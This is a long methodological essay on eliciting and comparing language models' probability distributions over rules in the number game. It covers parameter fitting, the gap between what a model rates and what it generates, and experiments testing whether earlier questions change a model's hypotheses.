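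A shift toward the prior could mean a larger a, a smaller b, or both. A smaller b would be sensible if the prompt doesn't say how the examples were chosen. A model that reasons in words may list the rules that fit 8 and 16 and then ask which is the most natural, a procedure that doesn't penalise "even numbers" for having 50 members. This explanation is a guess, but an experimenter can test it by stating in the prompt how the examples were chosen. b should be near 1 if someone drew them from the concept, and near 0 if someone picked them without knowing the rule. A model whose b is 0.5 under both prompts favours narrow rules to a fixed degree, regardless of the sampling.

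Reasoning also increased the use of evidence in a task with no informative prior. *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) tested people and language models on a game with four buttons. One button is biased and lights up red 90% of the time, while the others do so 50% of the time. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds and then names the biased one. A red light multiplies the odds that the pressed button is the biased one by 1.8, and a green light divides them by 5. All four buttons start out equally likely, so a has no effect and only the weight on evidence matters. Models with little or no reasoning did about as well in long games as in short ones, so they apparently made little use of the extra evidence. Reasoning models did better in longer games.

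Guiomar and colleagues also separated losses due to poor inference from losses due to poor choices of which buttons to press. They measured the first by how much more often an ideal Bayesian would succeed if it made the final choice from the evidence each player had gathered. Reasoning greatly reduced the losses from poor inference but improved the choice of buttons much less. The researchers then fitted four parameters to each player, covering memory, strategy, bias toward particular choices and awareness of which buttons were temporarily blocked. Reasoning moved the models' parameters closer to people's. So the number game does not show that reasoning makes models neglect evidence in general. The effect of reasoning in that game may be specific to the size principle, which a model has to infer from a story about sampling.

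### Whether every example counts equally

The two-parameter form gives each example the same weight b, which is wrong for some models. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* tests this with a sequence of 100 coin flips in which the chance of heads drops from 75% to 25% halfway through. The comparison model keeps a running count of heads and tails and multiplies both counts by γ before adding each new flip. At γ = 1 this is ordinary Bayesian updating, and at γ = 0.9 the counts never add up to more than about ten flips. A γ slightly below 1 described the language models better than ordinary updating, in some cases almost perfectly.

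Because the starting counts shrink too, such a learner forgets its prior as well as its old evidence. In the number game, a learner who discounts by 0.9 at each step would count four examples as 3.44. A fit that assumes equal weights would return b = 0.86 and a = 0.66. Both values depend on how many examples the prompt contains, though the analyst might mistake them for fixed traits of the learner. The analyst can detect the discounting by fitting the sets with one, two, three and four examples separately, since both values then fall as the sets grow, starting from a = 0.9 and b = 1 with a single example. The coin results come from small open models such as Llama-3.1-8B, so larger models may not behave this way.

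The same experiments show that a model may not use a prior stated in the prompt. When given 50 wordings of a sentence about a coin flip to complete, every model favoured heads. The base models, which had no training in following instructions, mostly stayed at 60% to 80% heads even when told how often the coin landed heads. Instruction-tuned models did somewhat better. If a model doesn't use the stated prior, fitting with that prior will lead to a wrong interpretation of the answers, as any other wrong prior would.

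### A good fit in part of the range

The May 2026 study also found that the models failed to extrapolate to parts of the number range that the examples did not cover. A fit can look excellent despite this failure. For example, "multiples of 8" and "multiples of 8 up to 40" both fit the examples 8, 16 and 24, and they agree on every number from 1 to 47. An analyst who asks only about those numbers will get the same answers, and estimate the same parameters, for a model that uses the general rule and one that stops at 40.

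A model that stops at 40 may be updating correctly. The capped rule has 5 members and the full one has 12, so under strong sampling the three examples are 13.8 times as probable under the capped rule. A learner who initially thought the capped rule a tenth as plausible as the full one would still slightly prefer it after seeing them. The absence of large examples is evidence for a cap, and how far it should count depends on the prior for rules with arbitrary limits. But a model might also be accepting numbers that resemble the examples, without using either kind of rule.

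Adding 88 to the examples helps, because it eliminates the capped rule. A model with the general rule should now accept 56, which is 32 away from both 24 and 88. A model that judges numbers by their closeness to the examples will accept 80 and 96 more readily than 56. The analyst can also estimate a and b from the answers for numbers up to 50 and use them to predict the answers for 51 to 100. If the predictions fail, the parameters summarise only the model's answers near the examples, and the analyst shouldn't describe them as its confidence in "multiples of 8".

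### People and o1-mini under the same fit

Bazigaran and Sohn fitted a different parameter, the rule bias λ, which is the share of the prior that goes to mathematical rules rather than intervals. Tenenbaum's model sets it at 0.5. The best value was 0.9 for people and 1 for OpenAI's o1-mini, which leaves no prior probability for intervals. They measured fit by the Jensen–Shannon divergence between predicted and observed answers, which is 0 when the two match and at most 1. Each human rate was estimated from at least nine people and each o1-mini rate from ten runs, so sampling noise would keep even a perfect model's score above 0.

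They also removed parts of the model. These variants all correspond to particular values of a and b, although the study doesn't describe them that way.

| Version of the Bayesian model | a | b | Divergence from people | Divergence from o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model, λ = 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| Full model, λ fitted | 1 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| No size principle | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.65 |
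| No averaging: most probable rule only | very large | equal to a | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| No averaging and no prior: narrowest rule only | 0 | very large | 0.66 | 0.42 |

For people, averaging over rules matters far more than anything else in the table. Removing the size principle from the standard model slightly improved the fit, from 0.36 to 0.33, whereas in Tenenbaum's original experiment it clearly made the fit worse. For o1-mini, removing the size principle worsened the fit most. Removing both the prior and averaging gave the best fit, but at 0.42 it is still worse than the standard model's fit for people.

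The two findings about o1-mini seem to conflict. With λ at 1 the prior excludes intervals, but the narrowest-rule version does well on single examples because it picks an interval of length one. Tenenbaum's prior gives very short intervals little weight, so no value of λ can reproduce this behaviour. The fitted value of 1 is also the highest possible, which often means that a fit is compensating for something missing from the Bayesian model. The fitted value is therefore weak evidence that o1-mini doesn't represent how close numbers are to each other.

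These findings agree with the May 2026 results that models favour narrow rules, but the two seem to disagree about the prior. o1-mini reasons before it answers, and its answers depended less on the prior than people's did, while in the May 2026 study reasoning moved answers toward the prior. *On Language Models’ Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences*, however, found that its five models showed no strong preference for narrow rules until they had access to the possible hypotheses.

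The choice of model probably explains part of this. OpenAI released o1-mini in 2024, and the other models Bazigaran and Sohn tried, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3-8B, generalised even less systematically. They did not run one model with and without reasoning, so their results can't isolate the effect of reasoning. Their prompts, which gave minimal instructions and encouraged a direct yes or no, may matter as much. A model that always gives the likelier answer will reject most numbers after a single example, even if it has averaged over many rules. Asking about the number 4 after the single example 16 would help to show whether a model averages over rules or uses only the narrowest one. A model that averages should accept 4, because the rules that contain it together have more than half the probability, while one that uses only the narrowest rule should reject it.

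The disagreement is also mostly limited to one-example sets. With four examples, o1-mini diverged from the standard model about as much as people did. Refitting both results without the one-example sets would be an easy check and might remove much of the conflict.

### When the reference model is wrong

All these fits assume that Tenenbaum's model is the right model to adjust, although its correlation with human answers was only 0.66. Lake and colleagues built a hybrid model that reached 0.81. They took the network they had trained to imitate Tenenbaum's model and trained it further on people's answers to 178 example sets, using another 26 to decide when to stop. The typical error in the predicted share of yes answers fell from 0.302 to 0.153.

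They also tried to repair the Bayesian model. Giving each of the 5,084 hypotheses its own freely fitted prior raised the correlation only from 0.66 to 0.67. Changing a is one way of changing the prior, so no value of a could have improved the fit to people's answers much. Adding a temperature to the posterior made no substantial difference either. Letting each hypothesis assign any probability to any number, which takes more than half a million parameters, raised the correlation to 0.78. Most of the misfit therefore seems to come from which numbers each hypothesis covers and with what probability, which a and b don't affect.

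Which model appears to fit better can also depend on whether a study reports correlation or typical error. A network trained only on people's answers, without first imitating Tenenbaum's model, had a correlation of 0.54, lower than the Bayesian model's, but its typical error of 0.221 was also smaller. The network apparently got the general level of agreement right but missed much of the pattern, while the Bayesian model captured more of the pattern but gave probabilities that were too extreme.

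Prystawski and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the classic models by having agents write new ones. For the number game, the agents' models predicted human answers better than the published Bayesian models did, on example sets that the system had not used in any run. The new models can be much more complicated, but removing parts of them showed that much of the complexity was necessary.

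The reference model is still useful for language models, because the strong-sampling posterior is the correct answer for a stated prior and a stated way of drawing the examples, whether or not people give that answer. But a poor fit is weak evidence of incoherence, since people fit poorly too, and a model trained on human writing may share some of their number concepts. Comparing the language model's score with the human score on the same questions, as Bazigaran and Sohn do, partly guards against misreading a poor fit.

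The hybrid method offers a stronger check, and it suits language models because their answers are easy to collect. An analyst could train a network to imitate the two-parameter model, train it further on a language model's answers, and test both versions on new example sets. If the extra training brings little improvement, a and b capture most of what is predictable in the answers. If it brings as much improvement as it did for people, the answers contain regularities that no setting of a and b can express, and these may distort the fitted values.

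## Comparing the three readouts on the same evidence

A model's yes answers, ratings and written rules come in different units, so an experimenter must put them on one scale before checking whether they agree. The experimenter can convert all three either into distributions over rules or into predictions about new numbers.

### Two common scales

Total variation distance is a convenient measure for comparing distributions over rules. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the weights, so it is 0 if two distributions are identical and 1 if no rule has weight in both. In the running example, the ratings, divided by their total, are 0.41 from the Bayesian posterior, and the generated frequencies (88, 7 and 5 in 100) are 0.17 from it. The ratings and the frequencies are 0.55 apart, farther than either is from the posterior, because the ratings spread the weight too evenly and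 the frequencies concentrate it too much.

Bazigaran and Sohn used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which stays finite even when one distribution gives zero probability to a rule that the other includes. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, another common measure, becomes infinite in that case. It would not work here because the generated frequencies are zero for two rules.

Yes rates are already predictions, and the sum used in the worked example converts the weights from the other two readouts into predictions. The table assumes that the same language model's yes rates, after correction for any bias, match those of the learner with b = 0.5 in the fitted model, who follows the size principle only partly.

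| Number | Bayesian posterior | Yes rate | Ratings | Generated rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| 12 | 0.16 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| 24 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.93 |
| 7 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.00 |

Comparing the readouts requires test numbers on which they can disagree. An experimenter who asked only about 32 would conclude that they roughly agree, and asking about all 98 unseen numbers is not much more informative. Across those 98, the predictions from the ratings and the generated rules have a correlation of 0.69 and differ by only 0.12 on average. The difference is small largely because both give zero to the 42 odd numbers outside the interval 5–20.

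Two distributions never differ by more than their total variation distance in the probability they give to any yes/no statement. The ratings and the generated rules differ by the full 0.55 on the statement "the rule is not powers of 2". No single number tests exactly that statement, since it would have to belong to the other four rules and not to the powers of 2. The number 2 comes closest, with a difference of 0.45. An analyst can calculate these differences for every number before asking any yes/no questions. But numbers chosen for their large differences exaggerate the typical disagreement, so it is best to choose them with half of the data and measure the disagreement with the other half.

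Noise also makes readouts look further apart than they are. If a model drew rules from the exact posterior, ten draws would lie 0.17 from it on average, and 100 draws would lie 0.05 away. A distance of 0.17 is therefore evidence of a real difference with 100 draws, but not with ten. The distance between two random halves of one readout's replies is a simple baseline.

### More correct, or more rule-like

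The May 2026 study of the three readouts found that models write simpler hypotheses than the ones they endorse on a list. This doesn't show that the endorsed hypotheses are better, and "correct" has several meanings here. A hypothesis can be correct because it contains every example or because it is the rule the experimenter had in mind, while a whole readout can be correct because its weights match the posterior.

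In the running example, every rule in either readout contains 8 and 16, and both readouts rank "powers of 2" first. The generated rules have clearly more correct weights, at a distance of 0.17 from the posterior against 0.41 for the ratings. They are also more rule-like, if that is measured by the share of weight on mathematical rules instead of intervals, which is 1.00 for the generated rules, 0.89 for the ratings and 0.90 for the posterior. A readout can therefore be closer to the posterior overall and still be too rule-like, so an experimenter should score correctness and rule-likeness separately.

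*Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* gives another reason not to assume that evaluation is the better readout, because what a model chooses to propose may contain information that its ratings lack. The generating model's selections favoured claims that a panel of language models rated unlikely, and those claims were true more often than the panel predicted. However, the study could not show that the selections followed the generating model's own stated probabilities.

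Candidate-list evaluation shows the model a list and asks for ratings, while self-generation shows no list and asks for a single rule. Two more conditions separate these two differences.

| | Rate the rules | Name one rule |
|---|---|---|
| List shown | Candidate-list evaluation | Pick a rule from the list, in 100 fresh contexts |
| No list | Rate one rule that the model wrote earlier, in a fresh context | Self-generated hypotheses |

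If the model picks "powers of 2" from the list in about a third of the contexts, as its normalised ratings imply, then the list causes the difference between the readouts, and the next step is to find out why. If it still picks "powers of 2" 88 times in 100, the cause is more likely the request for a single rule.

### Finding a rule and recognising it

One possible cause is that recognising a good rule is easier than thinking of it. Agarwal and Yamada (2026), in *Hypothesis-Driven Reasoning for Large Language Models*, found that supplying the right hypotheses raised accuracy from 35.3% to 92.0% on a task they had designed. A supplied hypothesis is also new information, so this result alone doesn't show that the model had trouble finding the right ones. Their own method, which extracts possible factors from past episodes and then repeatedly writes and checks hypotheses about them, is better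 evidence. It came close to the same accuracy without being given the answer, so the information was already in the episodes and the model needed a better search to find it.

People show a similar pattern. They reason almost as Bayes' rule requires when they can see the candidate hypotheses, but deviate from it when they have to think of the candidates themselves. *Where Do Hypotheses Come From?* (Ishita Dasgupta, Eric Schulz and Samuel Gershman, 2017) proposes that a person starts from one hypothesis, considers another, and moves to it or stays depending on which is more probable. The hypotheses visited serve as a sample from the posterior. This sample would match the posterior exactly after unlimited steps, but after only a few it stays near the starting point and misses most of the alternatives. A short search could therefore explain the deviation even if people compare hypotheses correctly.

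It also predicts that naming some members of a category can lower the category's judged probability, which should not happen under support theory. In one of their experiments, people judged how likely a scene with a table was to contain an object beginning with C. Their estimates rose when the question named likely examples, such as a chair, and fell when it named unlikely ones, such as a cow, apparently because people then spent their short search on poor candidates.

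The number game allows a similar test. The experimenter asks how probable it is that the rule is something other than "powers of 2", for which the correct answer is 0.256. One version of the prompt adds "such as multiples of 8". Another adds "such as the numbers whose English names contain the letter i", which fits both eight and sixteen but is an implausible rule. If the model errs because it searches too few alternatives, the first addition should raise its answer and the second should lower it. A model that has weighed all the alternatives should give the same answer to all three versions.

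Some of the gap could come from rules the model never found. In the running example, the model wrote only three of the five rules. If the experimenter drops the other two from the ratings and rescales the rest to sum to 1, the three rules get 0.47, 0.32 and 0.21, compared with 0.88, 0.07 and 0.05 in the generated sample. The distance falls only from 0.55 to 0.41, so most of the gap comes from rules that the model can both write and recognise.

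### Short names and uneven sampling

A model might also write "powers of 2" so often because the phrase is short and common. Piriyakulkij and colleagues build a preference for short phrases into their model of human number concepts, using a prior proportional to e^(−number of words). This prior makes "powers of two" about 7 times as probable as "numbers from five to twenty", which is two words longer. The prior is an assumption about which concepts people find plausible. In a language model, the same preference could come from habits of phrasing, regardless of how plausible the model would judge the rule to be.

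Such habits are strong enough to cause errors even where there is only one right answer. Zhang, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution*, trace some failures at counting and forming acronyms to models' learned prior over token sequences. The same prior probably also affects answers to an open request for a rule. However, a preference for short phrases is not a preference for simple explanations. Sun and Saparov (2025) reach the conclusion in their title, *Language Models Do Not Follow Occam's Razor*, using a benchmark for inductive and abductive reasoning, which involves inferring general rules and explanations from observations.

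An experimenter can't calculate the effect of phrasing and subtract it. *Verbalized Particle Posterior* (2026) points out that finding the probability a model assigns to a whole natural-language hypothesis would mean summing over its token distributions, which is intractable. Its method instead samples hypotheses by running the model once at each of several temperatures, then weights them by how well they predict the data.

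Changing the reply format is a more practical control. The prompt could give a code for each kind of rule, so that "W 2" means powers of 2, "M 8" means multiples of 8 and "R 5 20" means the range from 5 to 20. If short names cause the gap, ranges should be much more common in coded replies than in replies in ordinary words. The list of codes also shows the model which kinds of rule exist, so the comparison prompt should include the same list but ask for an answer in words.

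Phrasing can't explain every feature of the running example. "Multiples of 4" and "multiples of 8" are equally long, and the model rated them 50 and 60. If the model wrote the two hypotheses in proportion to those ratings, seven replies that each mention one of them would all name multiples of 8 only about 1.4% of the time.

Asking for one rule may sharpen the distribution, so that likely rules appear even more often than their weights justify. Sharpening whole hypotheses would leave their order unchanged. In the running example, however, the model rated "multiples of 4" above "even numbers" but wrote "even numbers" five times and never wrote "multiples of 4". Sharpening may contribute to the gap, but it can't be the only cause unless it acts on single tokens, which can change the order of whole hypotheses.

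An older comparison shows that sampling can favour one answer even when the evidence favours none. Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Cognitive Dissonance?*, tested 12 open-weight models from the spring of 2024 in more than 500 settings with dice, coins and random choices. Like *Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models*, the study compared multiple-choice answers with next-token probabilities, in this case for completing sentences such as "The die lands on face". Models that correctly gave the probability as 1/6 still strongly favoured 1 when completing the sentence. They also tended to favour the first letter when completing sentences about a fair choice between lettered options.

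This is close to an evaluation–generation gap with most of the usual causes removed. The six faces are known in advance, their names are about the same length, and nobody has to decide whether two wordings mean the same thing. Sharpening doesn't explain the gap either, because a uniform distribution raised to any power stays uniform. The remaining explanation is a preference for particular outputs. The models are now more than two generations old, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about current ones, but the experiment is easy to repeat.

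Mondal and colleagues scored the completions by, among other measures, the Chebyshev distance, which is the largest difference from the true probability on any one outcome. They scored the multiple-choice answers by the probability of choosing a wrong option. A completion score of 0.2 and a multiple-choice score of 0.1 therefore measure different things. To compare the two formats on a common scale, one would collect the stated probability of every face and measure how far those six numbers lie from 1/6.

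### What the list gives away

A list can also give the model reason to change its beliefs. A prompt that mentions only "a simple rule" leaves open whether ranges such as 5–20 count. A list that includes a range shows that they do, so a sensible model would raise its prior for ranges. The five models in *On Language Models’ Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences* showed no strong preference for narrow rules until they had access to the possible hypotheses, and they may have been responding to this kind of information.

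To isolate this effect, the experimenter can show the model a list of rules that all fail to fit the examples, such as "multiples of 7", "powers of 3" and "the range from 40 to 60", and then ask it to write its own rule. The list shows the model which kinds of rule are possible without including one that fits. If ranges now appear among the written rules, the original list had supplied information about the task. If they don't, but the model rates the range 5–20 highly when shown it, the model more likely failed to find the rule.

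The gap can also be an artefact of scoring. In the sample of 100 replies, 29 used a wording that isn't on the list, such as "2 raised to a whole-number power". An analyst who matched only exact wordings would count those replies as unlisted rules. This error would raise the distance between the generated rules and the posterior from 0.17 to 0.30. It would raise the distance between the generated rules and the ratings only from 0.55 to 0.57, so a real gap from the ratings remains after the error is corrected.

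Errors in merging most affect rules with many names, and they disappear when the analyst compares extensions. The analyst can check for them by rewording each listed rule in several ways and confirming that the coding procedure returns the original rule. A lenient judge could hide a disagreement rather than create one, for example by accepting "multiples of 8" as a loose description of "powers of 2".

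### What a comparison on logical questions adds

The recent study *From Atomic Evidence to Logical Composition* compares four readouts on the same items, although the task is not induction. Its questions have compound answers, such as "a marker AND chalk" for what one would use to write on a whiteboard. The method splits each option into simple answers and measures how strongly the model supports each one and its opposite. A paired choice, with the claim and its opposite as options A and B, did better than separate true/false questions, repeated generation and stated confidence.

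Paired choice was then used in a system that was much more accurate than ordinary prompting. Macro-F1, an accuracy score that gives every class of answer equal weight, rose from 48.3 to 77.0 on human-checked commonsense questions and from 47.6 to 75.6 on reading comprehension. For options of the form "neither X nor Y", it rose from 13.9 to 76.8 and from 15.2 to 73.4, respectively. These gains don't measure the advantage of paired choice over the other three methods, because the baseline is ordinary prompting and the system does more than paired choice. It also adjusts the scores using labelled examples, and a solver then combines them so that exactly one compound option is valid.

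That study's ranking of methods probably carries over only partly to induction. Its best readout is the one that most helps to identify the right answer, whereas the number game needs a readout that reports the model's weights faithfully, including weights on wrong rules. If the model is undecided, a faithful readout has to show that, even though a sharper one might score better against the answer key. The logical structure also differs, because a marker and a dry-erase pen can both be right for a whiteboard, but only one complete rule can be the one the program uses.

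The pairing is worth borrowing because it compares candidates directly. An experimenter could ask which of two rules is more likely to be the program's, reversing the order of the options in half of the calls, and read the odds from the token probabilities. If the odds are consistent, multiplying the odds for two pairs that share a rule gives the odds for the third pair. In the correct posterior, for example, "powers of 2" is 8.0 times as probable as "multiples of 8", which is 5.8 times as probable as "even numbers", so "powers of 2" is about 46 times as probable as "even numbers". Asking about that last pair directly tests whether the comparisons are consistent, without any assumption about the posterior. With five rules, four comparisons determine all the weights, which leaves the other six pairs for such checks.

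In the scoring step, the study found a problem with adjusting each score separately, because a score of 0.91 means something different when the other answers score around 0.9 than when they score around 0.2. Its adjustment therefore also uses each score's rank and its distance from the highest score. This seems even more appropriate for mutually exclusive rules, where a strong rating for one rule should always lower the others.

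### One distribution or several

Even with all the controls in place, a disagreement between readouts has two possible explanations. The model may have one distribution over rules, which each procedure distorts differently. Or it may have no distribution apart from its answers, and compute a new answer for whatever format the prompt requests.

In the running example, one distribution can account for two of the three readouts, the yes/no answers and the generated hypotheses, if we assume that generation sharpens it moderately and fails to find two rules. The yes answers imply weights of 0.49 for "powers of 2", 0.12 for "multiples of 8" and 0.09 for "even numbers". The rest is on the interval and the multiples of 4, which the model never wrote. If we drop those two rules, raise the other weights to the power 1.8 and divide by the new total, we get 0.89, 0.07 and 0.04. The generated frequencies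 are 0.88, 0.07 and 0.05.

The ratings are harder to reconcile with a single distribution, because they put the interval last while the yes answers make it the second most probable rule. Sharpening or flattening a distribution can't change the order of its hypotheses, so a defender of the single distribution has to add a specific explanation, such as that the model misread the wording of the interval on the list. With enough additions of this kind, the view could explain any result, so it is informative only if the experimenter measures the distortions separately. For example, a sampler with an exponent of 1.8, asked to draw from the bag of ten tickets, should name the label on five of them about 66 times in 100 instead of 50. If the model names it 50 times, a general tendency to sharpen is a poor explanation for its written rules.

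Some evidence favours the view that models work out each answer afresh. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) found that two models reported different probabilities when asked about likelihoods first, while question order had no such effect on people. Mondal and colleagues found that harmless changes of wording affected completions disproportionately. Neither result is decisive, because a model with a stable distribution would behave the same way if its readout were noisy and easily swayed by the prompt.

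A stronger test is whether what we learn from one readout predicts another. *Compositional diversity in visual concept learning* (2023) set up this test for people, who both categorised and generated drawings of invented alien figures. Its Bayesian model has separate temperatures for the prior and the likelihood, which play the same part as a and b in the number game, plus a lapse rate. If people bring the same assumptions to both tasks, parameters fitted to their categorisations should predict their drawings about as well as parameters fitted to the drawings.

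The same procedure works with language models. The analyst fits a and b to the yes answers, uses them to predict the ratings and the written rules, and compares those predictions with a new fit to each. Sharpening can account for some difference between the fits, but it multiplies a and b by the same factor, so the ratio a/b should stay the same. In the running example, this ratio is 2.0 for the yes answers, about 2.2 for the three written rules, and about 0.8 for the ratings, even without the troublesome interval. The yes answers and the written rules could therefore come from one learner, while the ratings look like those of a learner who gives the prior less weight relative to size.

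How much a failed prediction should count depends on what else could have caused it. *A Bayesian epistemology for LLM evaluation* treats this as an inference problem, in which the probability we assign to a claim about a model's abilities should depend on how plausible each computational strategy was beforehand, the demands of the task, and other factors that affect performance regardless of the ability in question. Inconsistent ratings are therefore weak evidence against a single distribution if the model also mishandles ratings in problems with stated odds, and much stronger evidence if it handles those problems well.

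Agreement between the readouts is ambiguous too. The reasoning models that Filbry and colleagues tested could compute an exact posterior from the information in the prompt. A model that did this in the number game would give matching answers in all three formats, even if it worked out the distribution from scratch each time. The source of the distribution makes little difference for predicting such a model's answers. It matters more for reading the model's hypotheses while it does something else, because a distribution that the model computes only when asked may play no part in its other behaviour.

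## Testing whether the measurement changes the hypotheses

If a model works out a distribution over rules only when a prompt requires one, that distribution may depend on what else the model has just read or written. Asking several kinds of question about 8 and 16 could then change the hypotheses the experimenter is trying to measure.

The worry that measurement changes the hypotheses covers three claims. Within one conversation, the model reads the earlier questions and its own answers before each new reply, and can treat them as evidence. This is called carry-over. If every question has a fresh context, there is no carry-over, and any difference between two readouts beyond noise must come from the content and format of the requests. Written reasoning is an intervention even in a fresh context, because the model reads several paragraphs of its own reasoning before it answers.

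### When earlier answers become evidence

Suppose a model follows the correct posterior for the examples 8 and 16, which gives "powers of 2" a probability of 0.744. The experimenter asks whether the program accepts 12 and then, in the same conversation, asks for a rule. The model's answer about 12 was only a guess, so it should not change the probabilities. But if the model treats its answer as a fact about the program, a "yes" eliminates "powers of 2" and leaves probabilities of 0.64 for the interval 5–20, 0.26 for "multiples of 4" and 0.10 for "even numbers". A "no" raises the probability of "powers of 2" to 0.889.

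Averaging can hide this error completely. If the model says yes 16.3% of the time, as its posterior implies, the average weight on "powers of 2" over many conversations is 0.837 × 0.889, which is 0.744 again. The weights are wrong in every conversation, but the errors cancel. They don't cancel if the yes rate differs from the posterior. With the rate of 0.39 from the running example, the average falls to 0.54.

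The experimenter therefore has to compare the conversations with a "yes" to those with a "no". This comparison is fair for one-word answers, since the conversations are identical up to that word and only the random choice of a token separates them. Only about 16 conversations in 100 will contain a "yes", so it takes fewer conversations to write the model's reply for it, "Yes" in half of them and "No" in the other half, and then ask for a rule.

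*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* directly tests the effect of question order, though on a belief about two people rather than a rule. A man and a woman work at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. The model is told that one of them recently performed surgery, and gives the probability that this person is the doctor. In half of the conversations, the model first estimated what share of doctors and what share of nurses perform surgery. In all 210 of these, Claude 3.7 Sonnet then gave a probability of exactly 1.00. When the questions about shares came last, its median answer was 0.95. The effect of order, measured by a rank correlation that is 0 for no difference and 1 for complete separation, was 0.74 for Claude, 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.33 for people. In the two models, but not in people, the effect also depended consistently on whether the man or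 the woman had operated.

This is probably because both models almost always put the share of nurses who perform surgery at zero. With that share at zero, Bayes' rule gives exactly 1.00, so Claude's later answer agreed with its earlier one. The extra questions seem to have both changed the answers and made them more consistent. An experimenter who had seen only conversations in that order would have overestimated how coherent Claude's answers are without the extra questions.

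In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues avoid this problem by eliciting priors, likelihoods and posteriors in separate conversations. They find that larger models update more consistently with Bayes' theorem, and the separate conversations rule out the explanation that larger models are just better at matching their earlier answers.

Earlier questions can also affect later answers even when they are irrelevant to them. Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026), in *Counting on Thinking*, showed seven models a series of letters, one per turn, and asked which of two target letters had appeared more often. In one experiment, each model played ten games in a single conversation, answered without reasoning, and learned after each game whether it was right. Every game had new letters, so earlier games gave no evidence about the current one. The models got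 worse from game to game, relied more on the latest letters, and became more confident. In the number game, a difference in answers after a rated list could therefore come partly from the longer conversation.

### Differences between fresh contexts

A disagreement between two fresh contexts is not evidence that measuring changed anything. The evaluation–generation gap is such a disagreement when each readout has its own context. *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* reports another. Claude Sonnet drafted 30 claims and kept ten. It was asked to keep claims that it believed with at least 55% probability but expected other models to put below 50%. In separate blind ratings, Sonnet gave 55% or more to only 27% of the claims it had kept, compared with 45% of those it had dropped.

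The selection and the ratings took place in different contexts, so neither could have influenced the other. Sonnet may have applied the rule badly, or the second half of the rule may have worked against the first, since claims that other models rate as unlikely are often ones that Sonnet rates as unlikely too. Either way, the result is about how two requests differ. To test whether one request changes the answer to another, an experimenter has to put both in the same conversation and compare the outcome with a conversation that has only one.

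### An experiment with five conditions

The basic measurement is the one used for self-generated hypotheses. In each of 100 separate conversations, the model is asked for one rule that the program might be following. The conditions differ only in what comes before this request.

| Before the request for a rule | Compare with | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (generation alone) | – | – |
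| Unrelated questions of equal length | Generation alone | The effect of a longer conversation |
| A rated list of wrong rules | Unrelated questions | The effect of seeing which kinds of rule are possible |
| A rated list that includes the fitting rules | List of wrong rules | The effect of naming rules that fit |
| Yes/no questions about 7, 50, 12, 24 and 2 | Unrelated questions | The effect of the numbers and of the model's answers |

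The unrelated questions should match the others in format as well as length, which requires two versions. One could ask whether each of five cities is on a coast, and the other could ask how likely it is to rain in each city tomorrow, on a scale from 0 to 100. Neither version mentions numbers that might suggest a rule. The wrong rules should be of the same kinds as the right ones, and so include a range, such as 40 to 60.

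In every condition, the final request should restate the examples. Otherwise the conditions would also differ in how far back the examples appear, and Xue and colleagues found that direct answers depend heavily on the most recent text. The request should also make clear that these are the same 8 and 16 as before, because a model might otherwise count the repeated numbers as two more random draws.

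Each of the 100 replies also needs its own complete conversation. Having the model rate the list once and drawing 100 rules from that transcript would take less computation, but all 100 would share the same ratings. If those ratings were unusually favourable to the interval, the experimenter would mistake one odd transcript for a general effect of lists.

In the list condition, the model both reads the rules and rates them. An extra condition in which the model sees the list and only has to reply "OK" would separate the effects of reading and rating.

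### Reading an invented result

Suppose the model writes the following rules.

| Hypothesis | Generation alone | After a rated list |
|---|---|---|
| Powers of 2, from 2 to 64 | 88 | 70 |
| Multiples of 8 | 7 | 12 |
| Even numbers | 5 | 6 |
| The interval 5–20 | 0 | 12 |

The differences are 18, 5, 1 and 12, which add up to 36 replies in 100. The total variation distance is half of that, 0.18. Two samples of 100 from the same distribution would also differ a little, and a permutation test estimates how much.

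The test assumes that the list made no difference, which would make the labels "alone" and "after a list" arbitrary. The experimenter pools all 200 replies, shuffles them, splits them into two new groups of 100, and computes the distance between those groups. Repeating this 10,000 times shows which distances arise by chance. Here the average is about 0.07, and only about four shuffles in 1,000 reach 0.18. Because the experiment makes four comparisons, a cautious threshold is 0.05/4, or 0.0125, and the proportion of shuffles that reach 0.18, about 0.004, is below it.

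Most of this evidence comes from the interval rule, which appeared 12 times after the list and never without it. A random shuffle puts all 12 replies in the same group only about once in 3,000 tries. Leaving out the interval rule and rescaling the other three to sum to 1 gives a distance of 0.08 between the conditions, compared with about 0.05 expected by chance. So there is little sign that the list changed the relative weights of the rules the model was already writing.

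The pattern also argues against a bias toward an even split over the options offered. *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* cites Fox and Clemen (2005) for this bias in people's probability judgments. If a list of five rules had pulled the model toward 0.2 for each, strongly enough to lower "powers of 2" from 88 to 70, "multiples of 4" should have appeared about five times, but it never appeared. The model seems instead to have picked up one specific rule it had been missing.

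The condition with the list of wrong rules would show whether the model needed to see the interval itself or only to learn that a rule can be a range.

In this example, the list also made the hypotheses more accurate. Their distance from the correct posterior fell from 0.17 to 0.09, and the implied probability that the program accepts 12 rose from 0.05 to 0.18, close to the correct 0.163. Showing the model the list therefore makes sense if the goal is good predictions, but we can't use those 100 replies to learn what the model would come up with unaided.

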